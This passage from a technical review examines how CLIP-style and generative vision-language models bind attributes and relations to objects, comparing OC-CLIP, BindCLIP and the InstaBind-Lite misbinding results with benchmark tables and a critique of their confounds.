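*Object-centric Binding in Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining* (Assouel, Bordes and colleagues, 2025) introduces OC-CLIP, a model trained to do the matching itself. A language model first splits the caption into objects and relations. "A red apple to the left of a blue car" gives the phrases "red apple" and "blue car" and the relation "to the left of", with the apple as its subject.

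The model then makes one image vector, called a slot, for each phrase. For every patch, it divides a total weight of 1 among the phrases, so a patch that counts fully towards "red apple" can't also count towards "blue car". A few extra learned entries take up patches that the caption doesn't describe. The score is

$$S=\frac{\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{M}\cos(n_i,v_i)+\beta\sum_{k=1}^{P}f(r_k,v_{s_k},v_{o_k})}{\alpha M+\beta P}.$$

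The first sum compares each of the M phrase vectors nᵢ with its slot vᵢ. The second sum covers the P relations, with f measuring how well each relation's text vector rₖ fits the slots of its first and second objects. Because f processes the two slots with different networks, swapping them changes the result. The model learns the weights α and β.

Assouel and colleagues compared OC-CLIP with an OpenCLIP model fine-tuned on the same collections of photographs. Chance is 50% throughout.

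| Test | Fine-tuned OpenCLIP | OC-CLIP, starting from OpenCLIP | OC-CLIP, image encoder from DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SugarCrepe, attributes swapped | 72.4% | 87.5% | 88.9% |
| SugarCrepe, objects swapped | 63.1% | 76.6% | 83.5% |
| Spatial relations, COCO | 45.6% | 86.3% | 89.7% |
| Spatial relations, GQA | 49.1% | 90.0% | 92.7% |

These are the largest gains on photographs from any method that still scores captions. DINOv2, which learned without captions, worked even better, so an image encoder doesn't need CLIP's training to produce suitable patches.

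The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using objects, though. OC-CLIP trained for 100 passes through the data and OpenCLIP for 20. The researchers describe their method as free of hard negatives, but part of its loss compares each relation with a copy in which the two objects are swapped. Removing that part lowered accuracy on SugarCrepe's relations from 80.5% to 72.8%. *No Hard Negatives Required* also objects that the language model does most of the binding when it pairs "red" with "apple". That is true of the caption, but OC-CLIP still has to find a region of the picture that is both red and an apple.

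*Lost in the Slots* (2026) argues that earlier work on structured representations has not shown whether existing object-centric methods are enough to solve binding. OC-CLIP's results don't settle the question either, since the model still gets about one in eight of SugarCrepe's swapped-attribute examples wrong.

*No Hard Negatives Required* tested whether a model could use the patches during training and then go back to a single vector. In addition to training on short phrases, the paper used each phrase to select the relevant patches, then compared the phrase with the result. This raised accuracy on swapped attributes only from 78.5% to 78.8%, and on swapped objects from 66.5% to 67.3%. Binding may have improved in the patches, but little of that improvement reached the pooled score.

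Song and colleagues' BindCLIP keeps CLIP's encoders frozen and trains only a scorer with about 520,000 parameters. Each word distributes a fixed amount of weight over the patches, and each patch can take only a limited amount, so if one word fills a patch, other words have to match other patches. The scorer compares two captions at once and gives more weight to the words that differ between them.

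Its gains are small. Accuracy rose from 53.8% to 57.2% on ARO's relations and from 61.6% to 63.5% on its attributes. On What's Up, it got both photographs right in 17 of 410 opposite pairs, up from 4. That is 4.1%, still below the 6.3% expected from guessing.

Song and colleagues also removed the matching from the trained scorer but kept each word's and each patch's total weight. The score fell by 9.5 points on tests like those used in training, mostly on spatial relations, but by only one point on ARO's relations. The matching therefore helps, but much of the benefit doesn't carry over to new benchmarks. They trained the scorer for 300 steps but kept the version from step 200, which they chose using separate photographs, so longer training may not help.

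### The cost of keeping the parts

CLIP B/16 represents each picture with a single vector of 512 numbers. Kang and colleagues' method needs all 197 vectors, which take 197 times as much storage. At two bytes per number, a collection of a million pictures would grow from about 1 gigabyte to 200. The spatial moment needs about three times the original storage, but it handles only spatial relations.

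Search also becomes slower. With one vector per picture, a search engine can use standard methods to find the nearest vectors without comparing the query with every picture. A table of similarities has up to 5,910 cells for each picture-caption pair, and a network has to process it to produce a score. OC-CLIP can store its patches in advance, but not its slots, which depend on the caption. It also needs a language model to split the caption and a separate pass through the text encoder for each phrase. BindCLIP compares two captions for one picture, so it doesn't directly rank many pictures for one query.

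A search engine could avoid most of this work by using CLIP to select a few hundred pictures and rescoring only those, but it would miss any correct picture that CLIP left out.

### Generative models that use the patch grid

Many generative vision-language models pass the patch grid of a CLIP-style encoder to a language model, which can combine any patch with any word of the question. Their accuracy is therefore another test of what the patches contain. *No Hard Negatives Required* built a LLaVA-style model on a frozen SigLIP encoder. On SugarCrepe's swaps, accuracy rose from 65.8% with SigLIP's native score to 77.0% with the generative model. On captions with a replaced word, which mostly test concept recognition, it rose only from 84.1% to 86.9%.

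Since the image encoder was the same, the improvement must come from what happens after it. Part of the gain may come from the language model's extra training and knowledge of language rather than from the patches. At 77.0%, the model still makes many errors. Campbell, Rane and colleagues had already analysed the failures of generative models as a binding problem in 2024.

In *InstaBind-Lite*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested binding among objects of the same kind, such as a row of differently coloured cars. They used 524 pictures containing groups of three to six objects, with 9,580 questions such as "What color is the leftmost car?" They counted an error as misbinding if the answer was correct for another object in the group.

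| Model | Correct | Misbinding, share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.4% | 34.0% |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 71.2% | 19.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 72.3% | 18.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75.9% | 13.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.7% | 14.0% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 80.1% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 81.5% | 9.3% |

For LLaVA-1.5, which uses a CLIP encoder, three-quarters of all errors were misbindings. Misbinding was rarer in the more accurate models but still occurred.

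In every model, 77% to 85% of the misbound answers came from an object next to the right one. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that neighbouring objects interfere with each other. These figures are clearly above chance, but a model that picked a wrong object at random would still pick a neighbour about 60% of the time, because most groups have only three objects.

Miscounting is another possible cause, besides interference between neighbours. Many of the questions identify an object by its place in the row, so a model could bind every colour to the right car and still miscount and answer about the wrong one. Cropping the picture to the object being asked about helped some models but not all.
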